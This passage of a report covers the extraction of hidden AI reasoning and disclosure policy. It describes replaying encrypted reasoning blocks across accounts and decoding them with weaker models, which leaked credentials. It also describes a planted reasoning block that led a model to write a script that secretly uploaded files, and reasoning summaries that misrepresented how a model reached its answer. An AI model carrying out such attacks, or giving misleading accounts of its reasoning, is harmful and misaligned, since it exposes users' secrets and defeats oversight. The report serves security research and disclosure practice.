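He reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programs. OpenAI called his report unreproducible, and he sent his scripts too late to change the outcome. Most replays had no visible effect, so a reviewer could easily have tried a few and seen nothing. Anthropic saw no security implications in either finding but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called that "a fine decision", though he had less faith in developers. In a later paper, Panfilov and colleagues attribute Anthropic's answer to the providers in general.

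Green still thought both companies should stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. He couldn't name a specific harm, but he advised "patching holes before you see the water coming through them". The companies had apparently judged the vulnerability by the weak exploit he could demonstrate. He published his post on May 29, and by July attackers targeting OpenAI were replaying encrypted reasoning between conversations. Fixing the keys in May might have prevented that part of their campaign. The attackers may have learned the idea from Green's post, though there is no public evidence of this.

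### Recovering reasoning from three providers

Panfilov and colleagues got a weaker model to write out a strong model's block, which solved the problem that Green had been unable to solve. The method worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The researchers did not have the original reasoning, so they compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported billing. In a later post on the study by Panfilov and colleagues, co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk reported tests on 120 programming problems per model. At all three providers, the recovered text was typically as long as the original, and 82% to 89% of samples came within 5% of the original length. A weaker model could have changed some words without changing the length, but it is unlikely to have invented most of the text. In some cases it also produced working details,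 such as passwords, that it could not have guessed.

The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from the 6,708 public sessions they had collected and found 367 personal details and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Some of these came from benchmark tests in which developers had given the model an invented person's passport and payment card, so the totals overstate the harm to real people. Another language model labelled the findings, which may have added some errors. The credentials from real users are the more serious finding, because anyone who decoded a working key could have used it.

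Many leaks occurred when users were trying to be careful. A user would ask the model to remove private information from a session before publishing it, and the model would list each secret in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to remove. The visible log was then clean, but the encrypted block of reasoning still listed the secrets. The user couldn't read the block, so the only safe choice was to delete it.

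Blocks could also carry instructions. The researchers created a block in which a model had reasoned about backing up presentations to an outside server, then replayed it in an unrelated conversation. The second model treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning, so when someone asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, it wrote one that also uploaded the file. The researchers demonstrated this on a few models and did not measure how often it would work against real users.

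### What outsiders could briefly see

The attack also let researchers check claims about hidden reasoning that they usually cannot verify. Providers show customers summaries of the reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of misleading ones. For one competition problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical attempt to solve it, but the decoded reasoning showed that the model had recognized the problem and stated the correct answer before trying to derive it.

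This matters for OpenAI's use of monitoring as a reason to hide reasoning, because outsiders who want to monitor models themselves must rely on the summaries. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider leaving older models' reasoning unencrypted so that more people can examine it. Competitors would still gain something from an old model, but less than from a new one.

The researchers also looked for signs that other developers had trained models on stolen reasoning. They gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 the first 1% of Claude's reasoning on each of 30 problems and let it continue from there. On 29 of the 30, Kimi K3's visible answer shared more phrases with Claude's answer than it did without the excerpt. Inkling, another open model, showed no comparable change.

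That result suggests distillation but doesn't prove it. Kimi may have learned from Claude's reasoning, or it may just be better than Inkling at continuing in whatever style it is given. The researchers tried to rule out the second explanation by giving Kimi the start of Inkling's reasoning, which caused no significant shift. But they used few problems, and they couldn't collect more reasoning because the providers had already blocked the attack. They say their analysis can't establish the cause.

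### How to stop a block from travelling

Panfilov and colleagues proposed two main ways to fix the design. One is to keep the reasoning on the provider's server and give the customer only a random identifier. The server would still have to check who was using an identifier, or someone could copy it from a published log and use it like an encrypted block. The provider would also have to store a lot of text.

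The other approach leaves the block with the customer but ties it to where it came from. Some encryption methods let the sender attach a non-secret label that must match before the text will decrypt. If the label contains the customer's account number, the server can compare it with the account making the request and reject a stolen block. Panfilov and colleagues call this the simplest and cheapest fix, and it needs no extra storage.

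Tying a block to a conversation is harder. The researchers proposed a chain in which each block's label depends on the reasoning in the previous block:

label(*n* + 1) = *H*(user, session, *H*(reasoning(*n*), salt₂), salt₁)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. If someone moves one block into an invented conversation, the fingerprints no longer match. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in the right order, but would need all of it instead of one block.

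A strict chain would also break features that customers use, such as splitting a conversation in two, switching to a cheaper model halfway through, or dropping old turns to shorten a long session, which developers call compaction. The researchers therefore suggested a looser version that checks the order of the remaining blocks but allows some to be missing.

Neither approach protects blocks that customers have already published. To protect those, a provider would have to retire the old keys, which would also stop customers from continuing old sessions. The researchers suggested a transition period in which customers could prove they owned a session and have its blocks re-encrypted.

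Even with perfect labels, a model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so a customer can stay within a single conversation and try to get the model to repeat that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call such reasoning "semi-hidden". Tying blocks to accounts protects other people's secrets almost completely, because an attacker can't use their blocks. It does much less to prevent distillation, because a competitor can generate its own blocks and then try to get the model that made them to repeat the reasoning.

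### What the providers are known to have done

Panfilov and colleagues told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the attacks before publication, and also informed Microsoft and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By August 2026, the researchers could no longer reproduce their main results.

Beurer-Kellner's post gives the most specific public account of how this happened. He says the providers "largely" fixed the vulnerability by checking blocks more strictly, for example by adding session information so that a block works only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. That would be close to the second root fix. But he doesn't work for any of the providers, and he gives one example for all three without saying which company did what.

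| Proposed change | What it would stop | What is known about the providers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning on the server | Decoding of published blocks | No confirmed case |
| Tie blocks to an account | Reading of other people's reasoning | OpenAI says it closed off a way to replay another user's reasoning |
| Tie blocks to a conversation and model | Decoding by a weaker model | Beurer-Kellner reports it, without naming a company |
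| Retire old keys | Decoding of blocks published before the fix | Unclear |
| Train models to refuse | Requests to repeat the reasoning | OpenAI reports further training, along with other defenses |

Anthropic apparently had some of the necessary technology before the report. In the July tests, almost any Claude model could read another's blocks, but no other model could read those from Claude Fable 5. The company must have had a way to restrict a block to one model, but had not used it for the older ones.

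Anthropic's public statement was cautious. According to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*, its spokesman, Michael Aciman, described short-term measures that the company was still developing and stressed that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys, entered Anthropic's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems. His account is consistent with the paper, since the personal data came from logs that customers had published. His statement doesn't help those customers much, because Anthropic's own models had decoded the logs.

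Google and OpenAI declined to comment for that article, although OpenAI later described some of its changes in its September account of the distillation campaign. Panfilov told reporters that his team's method could no longer recover private information but could still recover some reasoning. He thought removing the risk completely would require redesigning the APIs.

OpenAI's tests support his view that controls on replay are not enough, because the company also used model training and classifiers to reduce the success rate of such attacks to 0.2%. Even at that rate, about 32 of 16,000 attempts would succeed, so attackers who send thousands of requests can still benefit.

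There is little independent confirmation that the flaw was fixed. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog the day the paper came out that it seemed to be, but he relied on the researchers' statement and reported no test of his own. A useful retest would replay a harmless block from one account in another. If the API returns an error, the provider has probably tied the block to its origin. If the API accepts the block and the model declines to discuss it, the flaw may remain. OpenAI's October rule against attempts to extract protected reasoning could discourage even this test.

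The August fixes did not stop all extraction. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* on October 27 that the security company Xint had extracted raw reasoning from OpenAI's frontier models through another flaw in its API. Xint called the technique "compaction smuggling". The earlier fix may have worked as intended, since one feature can leak the reasoning while another is secure. But Panfilov and colleagues had warned that compaction, among other features, would be difficult to combine with strict checks on where a block came from.

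## Which disclosure norms from software security fit AI models?

The teams behind the repeated-word attack, the theft of model parameters and the book experiments all gave providers about 90 days before publishing. They took that period from software security, where disclosure practice has a 30-year history, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The period is based on assumptions about how companies repair software, and some of those assumptions don't hold for AI models.

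### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a flaw in a program usually told its maker, which could take as long as it liked to respond. In 1988, after a self-copying program disabled a large part of the early internet, the American government funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies. The center, now called CERT/CC, also passed researchers' reports to software makers. In its early years it generally kept the details secret until a fix was ready, so a slow company could leave its customers unaware of a flaw for a long time.

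Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing every detail at once. Many did so on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. Customers could then protect themselves, and companies had to act quickly, but attackers also read the list.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two, and the main dispute is about who decides when the wait ends. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. For over a decade, Google's researchers let the vendor (the company that makes the product) choose the date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero, a Google team that has searched for flaws in widely used software since 2014, therefore adopted a fixed deadline.

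### How the 90-day deadline works now

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch for a reported flaw. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch is released, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90, unless the vendor can promise a patch within another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

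Since July 2025, the team has also experimented with announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, wanted to help companies that build other firms' components into their own products, because customers stay exposed until the fix reaches their devices. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed reports sent to Apple a few days earlier.

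Most vendors meet the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

These figures show that 90 days is usually enough, but they don't prove that the deadline made vendors faster. An early success rate from Google (2015), 95% of 73 flaws fixed on time, is even weaker evidence because it counted only flaws reported after October 1, 2014 and fixed by the following February, which left out the slowest repairs. Project Zero's comparison over time is more useful. It found that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, although other changes at that company may have contributed.

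Software security has several other tools for handling reports. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish warnings, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they investigate and repair the flaws. The CVE system, which the MITRE Corporation manages, gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2020-1027, so that everyone knows which flaw is meant. Bug bounties, which date back to a 1995 Netscape program, give researchers a financial reason to tell the vendor first. The vendor decides which flaws qualify and usually asks the researcher to keep quiet until it agrees to publication.

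### The argument for a deadline

A fixed deadline makes sense if five things are true:

1. The vendor can fix the flaw in the time allowed.
2. Outsiders can check that the fix works.
3. Users can install the fix.
4. The flaw belongs to one vendor.
5. Publishing the details then does more good than harm.

All five usually hold for ordinary programs that people install on their own computers. Hosted AI models differ on every point, and some of these differences are reasons to publish sooner.

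### Fixing the flaw in time

Ninety days is enough to fix many flaws in an API or a filter, including those that Dropbox and Carlini et al. reported. But fixing the underlying cause of memorized text may require a new model, which takes much longer.

Some flaws outside AI are also slow to fix. Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware, which is often hard to change, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors from several manufacturers. It has extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Extensions work well for rare problems, but every large language model memorizes some text, so extending the deadline for memorization would mean extending it almost every time.

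A deadline also encourages companies to block the reported exploit without fixing the underlying flaw. Project Zero considers a flaw fixed when users can get a patch, and its researchers help check patches because a vendor's first attempt is sometimes incomplete. An AI company with 90 days to show progress can block just the reported prompt, and the researcher has no code to check.

One way to adapt the deadline would be to ask companies for a stopgap within 90 days, along with a public statement of what the stopgap doesn't fix. A company can write that statement on time even if it can't retrain its model by then.

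### Checking a fix from outside

When a vendor patches an installed program, researchers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Attackers make the same comparison and, according to Google Project Zero, quickly work out the flaw even if the vendor tries to hide it, so keeping the details secret after a patch does little to protect users.

Unlike installed software, a hosted model gives outsiders no old and new versions to compare. The provider can change its server without announcing it or renaming the model, and outsiders see only that a prompt no longer works. Secrecy is therefore more useful than it is for installed software, because attackers can't learn the flaw by studying the fix. Publication is also more useful, because outsiders won't test a fix for an attack they have never heard of. For example, Dropbox found the gap in OpenAI's filter after Nasr and colleagues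 had published their attack.

A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a failed retest is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. At the 0.2% success rate that OpenAI reported for attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning, an outsider would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and those attempts would look like an attack to the provider.

Variation also makes it harder to prove that a flaw exists. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts certain attacks on AI agents only if they work at least half the time. The rule doesn't apply to extraction, but such thresholds can exclude dangerous attacks. An attacker needs only one success to get a password, and an attack that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

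Researchers may not be able to tell exactly which system they tested. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms identify the system only by the model's name.

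A public record of fixes would help, but the CVE system is unlikely to provide one for extraction attacks on ChatGPT. OpenAI can assign CVE identifiers for its own products, but it generally does so only for flaws in software it distributes, not for flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy also excludes model behavior such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

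A reasonable argument for this policy is that customers use CVE records to decide what to update, and they have nothing to update when OpenAI repairs its own server. But researchers also use these records to learn whether a company knows about a flaw and when it made the fix. Without a record, they depend on the company's announcements and on whoever happens to retest the attack.

### Getting the fix to users

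The provider of a hosted model can protect all its customers at once, so the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches are usually unnecessary. A researcher may still want to wait a few weeks in case the fix fails, as OpenAI's first filter did. Dropbox published 50 days after OpenAI widened that filter.

Developers of open models can release a better version, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, which still contain the memorized text. Breitenbach and Wood warned that repeated-token attacks also work on many popular open models, and that organizations running these models must build their own defenses. Dropbox planned to release its repeated-token detector to help them. A private report to the developer would not reach most of these organizations, so publication may be the only way to warn them.

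Project Zero's early notices address a similar problem by alerting companies that depend on someone else's component. For extraction attacks, however, even a vague notice can reveal too much. If a notice in August 2023 had mentioned a report of "training data extraction from ChatGPT", people already sharing the repeated-word prompt might have realized that its output contained training data.

### One flaw, many vendors

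A technique that works on one model often works on others. Replaying encrypted reasoning, for example, worked at three companies. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers repeatedly came to them with flaws that affected several developers and asked where to report them. Usually the researchers had to fill in several different forms. The longest form in the survey, from MITRE, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security bounty form had seven.

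The survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, and promises not to restrict such reports.

Separate deadlines don't work when vendors share a flaw. Suppose one vendor patches it on day 10 and another needs the full 90 days. Under Project Zero's usual schedule, the details would become public on day 40, when the second vendor still had 50 days left. The researcher therefore needs one date for all vendors, which gives the slowest one a lot of influence over the schedule.

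Telling more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten companies had a 2% chance of leaking the report, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. Project Zero doesn't share its reports with third parties by default because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. These risks justify limiting the list to companies that can fix the flaw, but not leaving out a competitor whose customers are also exposed.

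CERT/CC has long coordinated reports of flaws that affect many vendors. Longpre and colleagues note that it and similar organizations have begun to handle AI flaws, but that few AI researchers know about these organizations.

### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix

Project Zero argues that publishing the occasional unpatched flaw barely helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one part of a longer attack, and turning that part into something usable takes skill and money. An attacker with enough of both could probably have found another way in. Vendors that miss the deadline also tend to release a patch soon afterwards, so the flaw is public and unpatched only briefly.

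These arguments are much weaker for extraction attacks. The prompt for the repeated-word attack was a complete exploit that anyone could type, and attackers can use a published prompt as a starting point for finding others. Any private data the model has memorized may stay in it until the provider withdraws the model. Publication therefore helps attackers more, and for longer, than it does in Project Zero's typical case.

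The harm depends on what the attack reveals. Most of the text that researchers have confirmed as memorized was already on the public web. Private information is more serious, because someone whose phone number is in a model can't remove it and may not know it is there.

Publishing an attack also warns users, and the warning is most useful when they can act on it. Developers who learned that encrypted blocks contained passwords could delete those blocks from their logs before posting the logs. A company that learns how easily fine-tuned models recite text can keep customer records out of its fine-tuning data. Publication also prompts research, as the repeated-word paper did at Dropbox.

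Secrecy also protects people only if attackers don't already know about the flaw. One of the main reasons Project Zero gives for its disclosure deadlines is that attackers often find the same flaws as researchers. This happened with encrypted reasoning, which researchers and distillers were exploiting in the same month.

Researchers can also publish the kind of attack and how much it extracts, but withhold the exact prompts. This gives attackers less to copy, but it prevents other researchers from checking the result or testing a later fix. Withholding the prompts makes the most sense when the attack exposes private data that its owners can't protect, and the least when the extracted text is already public.

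When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero's policy is to publish the technical details and stop treating the report as a security matter. Its reasoning is that people may freely discuss ordinary bugs, and this applies well to AI providers. If a company decides that reciting training data is merely model behavior, it has a weak case for asking researchers to keep it secret as they would a vulnerability. But researchers still have to consider the people whose data might leak, since they had no say in how the company classified the problem.

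### What the providers' programs accept

Whether a provider treats an extraction attack as a vulnerability depends partly on what the attack extracts. The table compares the published rules of three providers. Google's criteria for training data date from 2023, and the rewards for its AI program date from October 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Generally excluded from the security bounty as model output; occasional rewards for research papers | Excluded from the public bounty as model output; reports accepted by email | Accepted if the data is sensitive and not public |
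| **Model parameters** | The safety bounty accepts flaws that expose proprietary information; occasional rewards for research papers | Not mentioned; a flaw in the API's code might qualify | Accepted if the model is confidential and the copy exact; up to $5,000 |
| **Hidden reasoning** | Accepted by the safety bounty; up to $7,500 | Not mentioned; a flaw in the API's code might qualify | Not mentioned |

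OpenAI's security bounty excludes the content of a model's answers unless it verifiably affects the security of a service. The company's reason is that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair description of memorization, but the rule excludes the flaws that are hardest to fix. OpenAI may still reward academic research on the disclosure of weights or training data "in some very limited cases". For ordinary security flaws, the program pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT.

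In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty that covers model answers containing "proprietary information related to reasoning". Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500. OpenAI therefore pays for answers that reveal its own hidden reasoning, but generally not for answers that reveal a stranger's phone number. A researcher could argue that a leaked number can directly harm a person, and OpenAI considers reports of direct harm case by case. But OpenAI also requires a "discrete" remedy, and memorized text may not have one.

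OpenAI pays for reports of undesirable model behavior when it considers the risk serious enough. It offers $50,000, through a private program, for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards against biological misuse. A bounty for extraction attacks could work similarly, with a defined test and a payment threshold, even if no single change would fix the flaw.

The safety bounty also appears to reward the extraction of protected reasoning, which OpenAI's October 2026 usage rules forbid. For participants, the bounty's rules probably take precedence, because the security program's rules override OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict, and SecurityWeek reported that the safety program follows the same rules with some additions. Researchers outside the program can't rely on that precedence.

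The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code but not "model content and responses". Its disclosure policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, although Anthropic invites people to email reports of safety problems. Under these rules, a report that Claude recites a novel is out of scope. A report that the API accepts another customer's encrypted reasoning could be in scope as a flaw in the code, but Anthropic saw no security implications when Green reported this behavior. Reports that lead only to a warning in the documentation may earn $100.

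Anthropic also runs the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers must apply to join. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, although they may reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it. Such an agreement may be reasonable for tests of unreleased safeguards, but it fits poorly with research meant to inform the public.

Google comes closest to treating extraction as an ordinary vulnerability. Google (2023) published criteria that accept training data extraction if it reveals "sensitive, non-public information". Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still had a section on training data extraction in March 2025.

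The condition is hard for outsiders to meet. Researchers can usually confirm a memorized passage only if it is on the web, and Google can then reject the report because the passage is public. A researcher could avoid this problem by searching for her own private data. Google could also check a suspicious passage against its training data far more easily than an outsider could.

Google's criteria exclude copyright complaints, which go through another channel, so extracting most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini would not qualify either. To qualify as model theft, an attack must recover the model's exact architecture or weights. The 2024 attack found a model's exact width but recovered its final layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, so Google could have questioned whether it qualified.

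In October 2025, Google opened a reward program specifically for AI products. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $5,000 for model theft, compared with $20,000 for attacks that make a flagship product take harmful actions. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $15,000 for sensitive data exfiltration, but that category may cover only customers' data, not memorized training data. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems lists both training data reconstruction and model stealing.

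The programs also limit how researchers can test a flaw. OpenAI tells them to stop if someone else's data appears, report it and delete every copy. Anthropic asks them to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, and not to keep any data they collect. These rules work well for a leaking database, where one record proves the flaw, but they fit memorization badly, because measuring it takes thousands of outputs and other researchers can't check deleted results.

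Anthropic requires bounty participants to create their accounts with a special email address and attach their username to every request. If Anthropic extended the program to extraction, this requirement could make research easier, because the company could use these labels to recognize a researcher who sends thousands of unusual prompts.

### Who decides when to publish

A Project Zero deadline lets the researcher decide when to publish, but a bounty program gives the company much of that control. OpenAI asks participants to wait for its permission, which it aims to give within 90 days. Anthropic supports publication but asks researchers to wait for written confirmation, and it sets no time limit for giving it.

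OpenAI follows different rules when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its outbound policy doesn't commit it to a strict timeline, and lets it publish without the vendor's consent if, for example, the vendor is unlikely to act. OpenAI explains in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that it expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix. That is a good reason for flexibility, but outsiders who find a flaw in OpenAI's models could make the same argument, and the bounty does not let them publish when they think OpenAI has failed to act.

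### Reporting systems designed for AI

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending coordinated disclosure from vulnerabilities to flaws, a broader category including problems that arise without an attack. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under that definition, a researcher can report memorization by showing that the model does something its developer has said it should not do, without having to prove that memorization is a security bug.

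This depends on developers saying clearly what their models should do. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed more detailed model documentation and an independent panel to settle disputes between reporters and vendors.

An exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tested some of these ideas in August 2024. *To Err Is AI* (2024), the organizers' paper, reports that 495 participants examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of OLMo's safety program judged the participants' reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation, so a report could succeed even if nobody could repair the model quickly.

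For extraction, such a system could require providers to correct misleading claims. For example, a report showing thousands of memorized passages would give OpenAI good reason to qualify its statement that its models store no copies of their training data, and the company could do so within 90 days. However, OLMo's developer had agreed to take part and had published the model openly, so the exercise doesn't show how a company would respond to an uninvited report about a closed commercial model.

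Other proposals are meant to get reports to more of the people who need them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers where companies and agencies could subscribe to reports by topic. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

Longpre and colleagues built a working version of such a system. Their FLARE-AI form has only six required fields, and its early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. The form then produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can send to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI.

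FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws during testing, but the developers haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could save researchers from filling in a dozen forms, but each company would still decide whether a report counted as a vulnerability.

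## What does a researcher risk by breaking the terms?

The most likely penalty is losing an account. No company is publicly known to have sued a good-faith researcher over an extraction attack, and no prosecutor is publicly known to have charged one. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI companies had suspended accounts, but that none had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms.

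Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, also say that companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, for instance by accusing them of distilling the companies' models. Henderson and Lemley don't name anyone involved, so outsiders can't judge how serious the threats were.

### Losing an account

Few suspensions of researchers are on public record. Reid Southen, the artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced film frames, lost four accounts and never got his money back. On April 1, 2025, OpenAI deactivated the account of a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny*. OpenAI cited "violent activity" and "weapons creation" but restored the account the same day. Pliny had 93,000 followers and was already messaging someone at OpenAI, which may have helped him, but the article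 relies on his own posts and doesn't explain why OpenAI restored the account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) states that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Its example is the case of Southen, one of its 23 authors, so it doesn't add another case. The true number of suspensions is probably higher than the number reported, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may have nothing to publish.

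The researchers who carried out the best-known extraction attacks fared better, and OpenAI helped some of them. But many of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into the company's access programs. If that impression is right, researchers without such contacts face the greatest risk of a ban.

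A ban can disrupt more than one experiment. Suppose a doctoral student is measuring every month how much memorized text a model reveals. If she loses her account in March and wins her appeal in June, she has a three-month gap in her data, which she can't fill if the provider has changed or retired the model in the meantime. If her laboratory shares one API account, her colleagues would lose access too, including those who use the model for unrelated work.

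Researchers can lose more by going through an intermediary. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account. Its help page *Red Teaming* requires prior approval for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Customers who skip this step risk a ban from the whole platform, so they could lose access to every model on it after an experiment on one company's model.

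### Losing the chance to check a result

A filter that blocks a published prompt also stops other researchers from repeating the experiment. For example, once OpenAI had blocked the repeated-word attack, a second team checking how often it made ChatGPT recite training data would have got a refusal every time. The team could not have learned from those refusals whether the original figures were right or whether the model still had the text memorized.

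It is also hard to tell what caused the refusal. Longpre and colleagues point out that a separate moderation system may have caught the prompt, the model may have declined it, or the user interface may have cut off the answer.

To investigate further, the second team would have to reword the prompt until it got past the filter. OpenAI's rules forbid that, so checking the fix would break a clearer rule than the original experiment did. Dropbox did this in 2024 and OpenAI cooperated, but OpenAI's terms didn't guarantee that it would.

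Open models are only a partial substitute. A team can run the published attack on a downloaded model for as long as it likes, but the results won't show whether OpenAI fixed ChatGPT.

### How many researchers are put off?

Nobody knows how much research the terms prevent, because abandoned studies are rarely reported. Most of the evidence is testimony. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait for someone else to go first and then copy their methods, share sensitive findings only with close contacts, or choose milder topics, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images. They gathered these observations from "informal discussions" with colleagues and did not count how many people had changed their plans.

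A post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, makes the same argument, but eight of the paper's authors wrote it. Henderson co-wrote both, as well as the later article with Lemley, so the three publications provide much less independent support than they seem to.

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* is firmer evidence because it reports how the terms affected the research. The study went ahead but left out the commercial models that most people use.

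Terms may also influence people even when no court would enforce them. Henderson and Lemley cite psychological research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if it isn't legally binding. AI researchers may feel the same way, but her work wasn't about them.

The deterrent clearly doesn't stop all research. The book experiments and the attacks on encrypted reasoning all came after Longpre and colleagues warned about it in 2024. To measure how much research it does prevent, someone would have to ask a representative sample of researchers which studies they had dropped and why.

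### What a breach of contract claim would need

A provider that sued a researcher for breach of contract would have to show that the researcher agreed to the terms, that the relevant clause is enforceable and that the researcher broke it. To get substantial damages, it would also have to prove a loss.

A provider can usually show that a researcher agreed to its terms. Henderson and Lemley explain that most American courts hold users to a website's terms if they had reasonable notice of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, enforces terms that users must click to accept, but not terms merely posted somewhere on the site. Sign-in pages with a notice that continuing means accepting the terms fall in between. A researcher who has created an account and bought API access would find it hard to deny that she agreed. A colleague who only analyzes her saved outputs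 has made no contract with the provider, so the terms don't bind him.

Whether a provider can enforce its terms is much less certain, mainly because of a doctrine called preemption. In the United States, contracts fall under state law and copyright falls under federal law, which takes priority. A company therefore can't always use a contract to give itself a right that copyright law denies it.

In *ML Genius v. Google*, a website that had transcribed song lyrics it didn't own accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the claim because it was really about copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning would defeat many bans on distillation, since AI companies probably don't own their models' outputs.

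The comparison seems to fit memorized text even better. If OpenAI sued a researcher for getting ChatGPT to recite a novel, it would be complaining that the researcher had copied somebody else's book. OpenAI could make the stronger argument that it objects to people defeating its safeguards, whatever text comes out. Henderson and Lemley accept that clauses aimed at harms other than copying are more likely to survive a legal challenge.

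The result would also depend on where the case was heard. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighboring states, reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone, so the two rights are not equivalent. Many courts follow that decision and rarely find that copyright law preempts a contract. But in 2024, a California judge ruled against X, formerly Twitter, when it tried to stop a company from collecting public posts, because X's terms would have created a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

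In a lawsuit over stolen parameters, the main dispute would be about reverse engineering. American trade secret law expressly permits people to work out a secret by studying a product, but courts disagree about whether a contract can take that right away. Henderson and Lemley say the attack by Carlini and colleagues is closer to traditional reverse engineering than distillation is.

Even if a court upheld the clause, the provider would struggle to show how much money it had lost. A researcher who pays for her queries and reports the flaw before publishing may have caused embarrassment and some engineering work, but she hasn't taken any customers. The provider would have a much stronger case against a competitor that trains a rival model.

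AI companies have another reason to stay out of court. Many trained their models on websites whose owners object, and some of those websites now forbid such training in their own terms. If an AI company persuaded a judge that online terms are strictly enforceable, the websites could use the ruling against it.

These arguments are less reassuring to someone who has received a lawyer's letter. Henderson and Lemley concede that courts might enforce some terms, especially in the Seventh Circuit, and that users may give in to avoid a long lawsuit even if they would probably win it. A university might also settle to protect its relationship with the company. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose that lawmakers void problematic terms and penalize companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. A penalty would give companies a reason to delete such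 clauses. They currently risk little by keeping a clause that would fail in court, and it may still deter people.

### American computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. For years, many courts read the Act so broadly that breaking a website's terms could count as hacking.

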